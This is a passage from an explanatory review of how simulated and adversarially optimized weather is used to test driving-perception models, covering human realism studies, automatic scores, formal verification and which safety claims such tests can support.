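| Physics-based simulator | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

On single images, Gemini and the participants ranked all five kinds of rain in the same order, with TPSeNCE very slightly ahead of CascadeRS. But Gemini rated only eight images of each kind, and a score one point lower on one TPSeNCE image would have tied the two.

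The rankings agree much less. People ranked CascadeRS first and Cityscapes-Rain third, while Gemini ranked Cityscapes-Rain first and tied TPSeNCE with the physics-based simulator for last. Of the six pairs of simulators, people and Gemini agreed on the order of three and disagreed on two, and the sixth was Gemini's tie. This may be partly because people compared the four versions directly, while Gemini scored each image separately from 1 to 10. Tijink and colleagues also suggest that the lower resolution of the TPSeNCE images may have counted against them.

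People's preferences were fairly mild. If they had no preference, each simulator would average 1.75 points, and the winner averaged 2.2. TPSeNCE also had an advantage, because the researchers discarded its images with misplaced puddles.

A separate ranking supports the finding about wet roads. CascadeRS images with only streaks and fog earned 1,073 points. Images that also had reflections earned 1,272, and those with both reflections and puddles earned 1,351.

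### Fog that people prefer and fog that helps detectors

The 93% preference mentioned earlier for fog was for Clear2Fog, Mohamed and Huang's simulator, over an older set called Multifog KITTI, not over real fog. Each of 22 non-experts saw 20 clear photographs, each shown with two foggy versions, one from each simulator. The two versions had the same visibility, between 20 and 80 metres. Any two participants picked the same version about seven times in eight.

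Mohamed and Huang then tested whether the preferred fog was also more useful for training a detector. They trained detectors on simulated fog, then continued training them on real foggy photographs (fine-tuning). They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. When both simulators used the same distance estimates, the older simulator's fog led to a score of 0.279 and the better of two Clear2Fog versions to 0.272, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

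In a larger experiment, detectors scored lower when they trained on simulated fog before being fine-tuned on the real foggy photographs. A detector that skipped the simulated fog scored 0.255. Detectors that first trained on a large set of Clear2Fog images scored 0.245 or 0.249, depending on whether the fog density was fixed or mixed, and one that first trained on Multifog KITTI scored 0.236. Mohamed and Huang call this negative transfer and suggest that the detectors retained patterns learned from the simulated fog. But the comparison doesn't include a detector that first trained on the same streets in clear weather, so the lower scores could come from the different streets and cameras.

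Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, to ten times its previous value removed the loss in score. The scores rose to 0.257 and 0.261 for Clear2Fog and to 0.267 for Multifog KITTI. The largest gain over the real-only detector, 0.012, therefore came from Multifog KITTI, the fog that people had rejected 93% of the time. This gain is uncertain because the researchers compared learning rates on the test photographs and left the real-only detector at the default rate.

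These results give no reason to think that simulated fog that looks more realistic to people is also closer to real fog in its effect on a detector. Mohamed and Huang suggest that people judge colour and consistency across the scene, while detectors rely on features of the objects. Tremblay and colleagues found something similar with rain. The network's convincing images affected an object detector about as much as physics-based rain at 100 millimetres per hour, but barely affected a program that estimates distance.

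### What automatic scores measure

Automatic scores are cheaper than human studies, but they often measure something other than realism. One such score, NIQE, compares fine brightness patterns in an image with those of good-quality photographs, and a lower score is better. Gao and colleagues used it to compare their optimized haze with other attacks. On ImageNet, averaged over the four target classifiers, ordinary pixel noise from an iterative search scored about 5.1, and the varying haze scored slightly worse, at about 5.7.

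Two other results show why this ranking can't determine which image looks more like weather. An attack that changes colours scored about 5.0, although in one example it turned green leaves red. Smoothed pixel noise scored 5.0, the same as uniform haze, even though Gao and colleagues describe the noise as easy to see. They conclude that NIQE "cannot reflect the image quality perfectly" and argue from sample images that their haze looks the most natural. NIQE may also give a poor score to an accurate picture of fog, because it is based on good-quality photographs and real fog removes contrast and detail.

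The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) at least uses real bad weather as its reference. It passes two collections of images through a classifier called Inception and compares the average and spread of the features that the classifier computes. A lower distance means that the collections are more alike. Tijink and colleagues compared simulated rain with real rain from a collection called ACDC and found these distances:

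- Clear photographs with no rain added: 118
- Cityscapes-Rain: 145 to 158, depending on the amount of rain
- Physics-based rain at 20 millimetres per hour: 116
- Physics-based rain at 100 millimetres per hour: 299
- CascadeRS: 99 at its lowest intensity and 165 at its highest

By FID, pictures of dry streets are closer to pictures of real rain than most of the simulated rain is. FID reflects everything in the pictures, including the camera and the streets, and heavy rain can score badly because the reference collections contain few examples of extreme rain. The best-scoring method also depends on the reference collection. On average, TPSeNCE was closest to ACDC, which has many pictures with drops on the lens, while CascadeRS was closest to a second collection of real rain.

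### Ratings of optimized weather

Zhai and colleagues did ask people about rain tuned by a search. Thirty students rated 60 images on a five-point scale, ten with the optimized rain and ten from each of five other sets of simulated rain. The optimized rain and a physics-based set received similarly high scores. Zhai and colleagues say this confirms that their rain looks real, but the students rated no real photographs. The three rain studies above did include real photographs, and in all three, physics-based rain scored far below real rain, so matching physics-based rain is weak evidence that the optimized rain looks real.

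Optimized haze was less convincing in *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026), which describes an attack on AI systems that retrieve reference material about satellite images. Thirty people judged whether the cloud and haze in one optimized image looked artificial or fully natural, and 21 chose artificial. AI models given the same task split almost evenly, with 19 votes for artificial and 18 for natural.

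If all 30 people had guessed, with a 50% chance of either answer, 21 or more would have chosen "artificial" only about 2% of the time. But the result should be compared with how often people call real haze artificial, which they may also do, especially after being prompted to look for signs of editing. If they did so for 70% of real satellite images, the optimized image would be as convincing as a real one. Neither this test nor Machiraju and Balasubramanian's small check of tuned fog can separate the effect of the search from that of the simulator.

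Schmalfuss and colleagues claim that people can't distinguish their optimized snow from random snow. They support this with pairs of example images in which the flakes hardly move. The claim is plausible for those examples because the search penalizes large movements, but they did not test it on participants. No published study appears to have tested whether people can tell optimized weather from random weather made by the same simulator.

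### Telling optimized from random weather

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested how realistic images look after an attack changes their colours or texture, and the same method could be used for simulated weather. The 598 participants saw an attacked image beside its original for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They judged 600 pairs for each of the two attacks, with at least ten judgements per pair. People chose the attacked image 47.6% of the time when its colours had been changed and 43.3% when its texture had. The paper concludes that people had a hard time telling the images apart. But with at least 6,000 judgements per attack, chance would typically move the result by less than one percentage point, so people were probably doing slightly better than guessing.

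For weather, both images in a pair should be made from the same photograph with the same simulator and budget, one with optimized settings and the other with random settings. Otherwise people could pick out the optimized image because it is simulated. Participants would first practise on labelled examples, since few people know what to look for, and then say which image in each new pair was optimized, a task where guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

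The raindrops by Guesmi and colleagues would make good pairs because both images can have drops of the same number and size that differ only in position. For the snow by Schmalfuss and colleagues, participants should see both video frames in alternation, because the search can make neighbouring flakes move in different directions, which participants couldn't see in a single frame.

A result near 50% is not enough to show that people can't tell the difference, because a small study could miss a real ability. The researchers have to decide beforehand how much ability they would ignore. If people see the difference in a share g of the pairs and guess in the rest, their accuracy is

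g + (1 − g)/2

An accuracy of 55% therefore means that they see it in 10% of pairs. Suppose the researchers want to rule out an accuracy of 55% or more. They accept a 5% risk of passing the snow when the true accuracy is 55%, and a 10% risk of failing it when people are only guessing. The number of independent judgements they need is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.55 × 0.45) + 1.282 × 0.5) / 0.05]² ≈ 852

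The simulated snow would pass if people were right in at most 444 of the 852 judgements. Judgements by the same person or about the same photograph are not fully independent, so it would be sensible to double the number to about 1,700. That would take 85 people judging 20 pairs each, which is well within the size of the studies above.

If people can tell the images apart, a second set of pairs could show what difference they notice. The researchers would shuffle the optimized brightness values among the flakes and pair the result with the original optimized snow. Both versions contain the same brightness values, so anyone who still sees a difference must be responding to their arrangement. The researchers could measure perceived realism separately by adding real snow photographs and asking people whether each single image is real.

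Even if people can't tell optimized snow from random snow, the optimized snow could still be far from typical of the random draws. In the snow test by Kaufmann and colleagues, ResNet-50 misclassified 25% of images with random snow and 97% of images with snow optimized against it. Given equal numbers of both, someone who knew the correct labels could call an image "optimized" whenever ResNet-50 was wrong and "random" otherwise, and would be right 86% of the time without looking at the snow.

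## What results on optimized weather allow a safety claim to say

A developer who has tested a camera system on optimized weather may want to claim that the system will work on real roads. How well the results support that claim depends on how much two sets of images overlap. Let R be the set of all images, however rare, that real weather could produce at the system's camera within its operational design domain. Let S be the perturbation set, which contains all images that the simulator can produce within the budget.

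A proof that the system is correct on every image in S covers all real weather only if S contains R. A photograph taken through a drop of water on the lens belongs to R, but a fog simulator can't produce it, so a proof about simulated fog doesn't cover it.

More free settings would let the simulator reach more of R, but they would also add patterns that no weather could form. The system will probably fail on some of these, as the classifiers did when Gao and colleagues let haze vary across the picture, and any such failure rules out a proof over S. A proof over a large S is therefore more useful but harder to get, and a failure found in a large S is less likely to be one that real weather could cause.

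A failure in S but outside R shows a flaw in the model but doesn't by itself show a hazard on the road. The model may also fail in similar weather that can occur. To check, the developer can move the settings to the nearest ones that real weather could produce, for example by replacing patchy haze with uniform haze of the same average density, and run the model again. If the model still fails, the developer can then estimate how often such weather occurs.

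A gradient search that finds no failure proves nothing about the settings it did not test. Even a search over one setting can miss a failure. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added uniform haze to a picture of a truck, with a strength h from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze), and looked for the weakest haze that made a small classifier fail. The search did not use gradients but repeatedly halved the interval. The classifier failed at h = 0.5 and was right at 0.25, so the search continued between those values and reported 0.365. A formal verification program then found that the classifier already mistook the truck for a car at 0.0723. The search missed this failure because the classifier was right again by 0.18.

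Average accuracy over S depends on how often the tester chose each setting, so it is not a failure rate in use. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) tested models at eight visibilities from 250 metres down to 2 metres, each half the one before. Four of these are below 16 metres, and drivers rarely encounter visibility that low. The paper avoids the problem by reporting accuracy at each visibility separately. An average over optimized images is even less like a failure rate, because the search picks the worst setting it can find for each photograph.

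### Checking every setting of uniform fog

Uniform fog has only two settings, density and brightness, so a developer can cover S almost completely. A grid of 101 densities and 21 brightness levels has 2,121 combinations, which would take about six seconds per photograph to run at the speed of the ResNet-50 in the PRoA tests. Even ten values for each of six rain settings would give a million combinations.

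Testing on a grid leaves the settings between grid points untested. Suppose the true class leads every other class by at least m at two neighbouring settings, and the lead can change by at most L per unit of distance between settings. If the two settings are less than 2m/L apart, the classifier can't fail anywhere between them. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses such limits, known as Lipschitz bounds, for changes in camera viewpoint.

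Formal verification can close the gaps without a grid. DeepCert describes haze as

x′ = (1 − h)x + hC

where C is the colour of the haze. As h rises, every pixel moves in a straight line from its own colour to C. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Until one of these units switches on or off, every class score also changes in a straight line. If the true class leads at both ends of such a stretch, it leads everywhere in between, so a finite number of checks covers infinitely many levels of haze. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same property to alter a network so that it is right at every level between a clean picture and its foggy version.

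Paterson and colleagues gave this problem to Marabou, a program that either finds a haze level at which some wrong class scores at least as high as the true one or proves that none exists. They ran it on 30 pictures of one speed sign with two small networks, which recognized 82% and 85% of clean signs. They tested a larger network, which recognized 99%, only by search. For all 30 pictures, the proofs gave the same limits as the searches.

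The simulated haze has the same strength everywhere in the picture, so it matches uniform fog only if everything in the picture is equally far away. This is roughly true of a close-up of a road sign, for which h = 1 − exp(−βd), where h is the haze strength, β is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the sign. One sign made the first network fail at h = 0.451 and the second at h = 0.225. If the sign is 20 metres away, the first network fails when visibility drops to about 100 metres, and the second when it drops to about 235 metres. A test with pixel noise would not have revealed this difference, because both networks failed at the same noise level, about half a step on the 255-step scale of pixel values.

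In a street with objects at many distances, the pixels follow curves instead of straight lines as β rises. A verifier can then divide the two settings into small boxes:

1. For one box, calculate the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can have.
2. Try to prove that no picture within those limits changes the classifier's answer.
3. If the proof fails, split the box and try again.

Raising β from 0.060 to 0.061 changes the dark car's pixel values in the earlier example by only about one step out of 255, so each box is equivalent to a very weak pixel attack. Proofs of robustness to such attacks are feasible for small networks.

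*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) proves results about a classifier's robustness to fog from a generative network. The network turns a clean picture and a list of numbers into a foggy version. The researchers took 100 small CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier recognized and let the numbers vary within a limit δ. They certified 84 pictures at δ = 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. The rest were either real failures or cases that the program could not settle in 20 minutes.

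The "real-world" in Wu and colleagues' title overstates the result, because their generator learned its fog from artificially altered pictures. Training on photographs of real fog would improve the generator, but a gap between its pictures and real ones would remain. The theory behind the method shows only that, under favourable conditions, a real foggy picture is probably close to one the generator can make. A proof about the generator's pictures doesn't cover a real picture that is merely close to one of them, so the proof would also have to allow for pixel changes as large as the gap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator and want people to check its pictures.

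Some work could verify only classifiers smaller than ResNet. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checked driving networks, including a ResNet18, under motion blur and under brightness from 50% to 150% of normal. Each check took less than a second. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) still finds that verification generally works only for modest-sized networks, and that realistic sensors are hard to model when the environment disturbs them.

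### What simulated weather leaves out

Most of the attacks described so far add one kind of weather to a photograph taken on a dry day through a clean lens. The rain attacks by Zhai and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues add streaks but not a wet road or spray from other vehicles. In the example by Vassilev and colleagues, a wet road nearly doubles the stopping distance. Images don't capture this increase, so a safety claim needs separate evidence about braking, however large S is.

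Water and dirt on the lens are another gap. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey, explains that drops can put parts of the picture out of focus, snow and ice can cover the lens completely, and fog can condense on it. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a tool for testing driver-assistance systems, simulates drops and flakes that stay on the lens and drift across the view from frame to frame. Its developers note that laying weather over the whole picture can't reproduce this effect.

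A road test suggests that water on a camera's lens greatly reduces pedestrian detection in rain. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, measured how often a small detector found a pedestrian in view of a car's camera. It found the pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather, 8.3% in rain, and 41.6% in rain with a jet of air blowing water off the lens. If the rain was equally heavy in both rain recordings, water on the lens caused at least a third of the loss, since the jet did not affect the rain farther away. Each figure comes from a single 100-second recording, so the exact share is uncertain.

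Glare can hide objects even in clear air. *FlareX* (2025), an image dataset for training models to remove lens flare, includes examples in which a detector misses bicycles and motorcycles until the flare is removed.

S can also miss part of R within a single kind of weather. Fauzan and Surya matched the five fog levels of ImageNet-C to physical fog with the same loss of contrast, and got typical visibilities of 110 metres for the weakest and 55 metres for the strongest. They then asked five small vision-language models to identify an object in each of up to 1,000 photographs. Accuracy varied by only 2.2 percentage points across the ImageNet-C levels, but by 55.4 points across their own range. It was halfway between its clean value and pure guessing at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. (They use the 2% definition of visibility, so all these distances would be about a quarter shorter under the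 WMO's.)

Accuracy collapsed when visibility fell to 16 metres, which was roughly the typical distance in these photographs (about 14 metres). By the same ratio, a vehicle 100 metres away would disappear at a visibility of about 100 metres, so fog can harm a driving system well before visibility falls to 16 metres. A claim about fog should therefore state both the visibility and the distance to the object.

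Weather effects often occur together, and a detector that passes a test on each one separately can still fail when they combine. Suppose a detector needs 25% of an object's normal contrast. Fog that leaves 30% is harmless on its own, and so is a film of dirt that leaves 40%, but together they leave 12% and the detector fails. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (Otte, Yang and Oswan, 2024) searched for combinations of rain, fog, blur and noise that harm a network that finds railway tracks, and found weaknesses specific to certain groups of pictures. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), which tests programs that track a camera's position, combines rain with dirt on the lens, from 3 millimetres of rain per hour with 15 specks of dirt to 200 millimetres per hour with 150 specks.

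Developers can also test a real camera in artificial weather. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes closed test sites, including PAVIN, a French platform that produces fog and rain in a controlled space. Tests at such sites include the lens and the sensor, which simulators often leave out, although artificial rain may differ from natural rain.

### Which conditions do the most damage

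Tests of five detectors by Mahin, Das and colleagues help show which of these gaps matter most. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), they trained the detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them on real photographs from ACDC. The table gives the range of losses across the detectors, as a percentage of each detector's clear-weather score.

| Condition | Average of four classes | Cars | Pedestrians |
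|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0–11% | 9–13% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 0–0.5% | 1–11% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 6–15% | 21–27% |
| Night | 50–63% | 22–34% | 35–49% |

Darkness caused by far the largest losses, though most work on optimized weather concerns fog, rain and snow. The averages exaggerate some differences because they give buses and trucks as much weight as cars. The night photographs contain only 22 trucks and the fog photographs only 23 buses, so a few vehicles can change the result considerably. The clear photographs also come from another collection, and its different streets and cameras may cause some of the losses and hide part of the harm from fog.

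Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) avoided that problem in *Beyond Clear Skies* by simulating the same scenes in clear and bad weather. Their detectors look for drones above a city. Snow increased the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false alarms barely changed. Rain lowered detection scores less than either, whereas in the real photographs it was usually worse than snow. This may be because the simulator leaves out drops on the lens, but the targets also differ, so the comparison can't show whether that is the reason.

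Fog caused almost no loss in tests by Mahin and colleagues but was among the most harmful conditions in separate tests by Lenhard and colleagues and by Vassilev and colleagues. The density of the fog may have differed greatly between these tests, and the word "fog" in a safety claim could refer to the fog in any of them.

A claim that the system will slow down when it can't see needs separate evidence. In the thickest fog that Fauzan and Surya tested, all five models were practically guessing, yet four of them assigned an average probability of 68% to 84% to their answers. When the list of answers included an option for images too unclear to decide, those four chose it for 85% to 97% of the questions at a visibility of 8 metres. With yes-or-no questions in the same fog, they chose it at most 10% of the time. Whether such a model reports that it can't see therefore depends heavily on the format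 of the system's questions.

### AdvRD and real raindrops

The best evidence that optimized weather can help with real weather comes from Liu and colleagues, who sprayed real drops on glass in front of a camera. Their simulator, AdvRD, learns what drops look like from photographs:

1. A generator takes a clean picture and 64 random numbers and produces a picture with drops. It learns from 1,119 pairs of photographs, one with real drops and one without.
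2. A second network learns to tell the generated pictures from real ones, and training rewards the generator for misleading it.
3. A ResNet-50 classifies the generated pictures. Training pushes its loss towards 2, at which the true class has a score of about 14%.
4. After training, a gradient search adjusts the 64 numbers to make a chosen classifier fail. It uses up to 25 random starting points with ten steps from each.

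Liu and colleagues added the third step because only a few of the generator's drops misled a classifier without it.

The realism check used the FID between two halves of the real photographs, which was 33.28, as a baseline. When AdvRD drops were added to the clean versions of the first half, the FID between those images and the second half was 34.03, only 1.023 times as large. Training the generator for greater harm raised the ratio to as much as 1.180.

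Using the distance between two sets of real photographs as a baseline makes this a better test than most weather attacks have had. But drops cover only a small part of each picture, and FID also reflects the rest of the scene. Liu and colleagues don't report the distance for the clean pictures. If it were also about 34, we could learn little about the drops from the ratio. The generator also learned from the same collection, so the test doesn't show how realistic its drops look in new scenes.

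With five random draws from the trained generator per photograph, at least one misled a ResNet50 on 51.2% of photographs, so a single draw must have misled it at least 13% of the time on average. On three other classifiers, random draws succeeded on 48% to 59% of photographs and the gradient search on 88% to 91%. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of random draws in that comparison, so the search may have had more attempts. The gap is much smaller than the one Kaufmann and colleagues found for snow, but the third step had already trained the generator to produce harmful drops.

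Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers on a set of pictures, half of which had AdvRD drops. The next table compares them with classifiers given standard training. As before, the figures for real drops count videos with at least one misclassified frame, not single frames.

| Photographs | Simulated drops, before → after | Real drops, before → after | Accuracy on clean pictures, before → after |
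|---|---|---|---|
| General collection | 64.5% → 29.0% | 92% → 69% | 76.1% → 73.4% |
| Chinese road signs | 72.6% → 18.2% | 54% → 27% | 98.1% → 99.7% |
| German road signs | 66.6% → 23.5% | 59% → 37% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

After the training, real drops made the classifiers misread 25% to 50% fewer photographs, and simulated drops 55% to 75% fewer. Much of the benefit carried over to real water, whereas the Clear2Fog experiments could not show as much for fog. The classifiers also became more accurate on clean road signs, so some of the improvement may come simply from training on more varied pictures.

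Liu and colleagues did not train a classifier on random drops, but these might have worked as well as optimized ones, since training on random snow helped against optimized snow in tests by Schmalfuss and colleagues. But ordinary generated drops seldom caused a classifier to make errors, and training on pictures it already classifies correctly may help it less. To find out whether optimization improves training, researchers could train one copy of a classifier on drops from a generator without the third step, another on random draws from the full AdvRD generator, and a third on optimized drops, then test all three on the same videos of real drops.

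### Two claims about one shuttle

A hypothetical driverless shuttle runs between an airport terminal and its car park by day, at up to 20 mph. It needs about 26 metres to stop on a wet road, according to the formula from Vassilev and colleagues. Its developer takes 2,000 clear daytime photographs at random moments on the route and measures the distance to everything in them. The developer then adds uniform fog to each photograph at every combination of 101 densities, with visibilities from 100 to 1,000 metres, and 21 levels of brightness. The detector finds every vehicle within 30 metres in all 4.2 million images.

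The developer also tests simulated snow. A gradient search makes the detector miss a vehicle in 97% of the photographs, while one random draw per photograph does so in 2 of the 2,000. There are no tests with real weather. The evidence would support this claim:

> In simulated uniform daytime fog with a visibility of 100 to 1,000 metres, the detector found every vehicle within 30 metres at all 2,121 settings we tried on each of 2,000 photographs from the route. We are 95% confident that the same would be true of at least 99.8% of clear daytime photographs taken on the route in this way. By searching through simulated snow, we found snow that made the detector miss vehicles in 97% of the photographs, and we do not know how often real snow would do so. We have not tested patchy fog, wet roads, spray, glare or water on the lens.

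The 99.8% figure comes from the 3/n upper limit on the failure rate when n tests produce no failures, which is 0.15% here. The figure applies to new photographs with the same simulated fog, not to real fog.

The same evidence would not support this claim:

> The shuttle is safe in fog and snow. It withstands worst-case fog down to a visibility of 100 metres, and its failure rate in snow is 0.1%.

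A claim about "worst-case fog" would have to cover patchy fog and a wet lens, and the developer tested neither. The 0.1% figure is an average over the simulator's random snow, which nobody has compared with the snow that falls at the airport. Even with a perfect detector, the shuttle would be unsafe if its brakes or its response to a detected vehicle failed.
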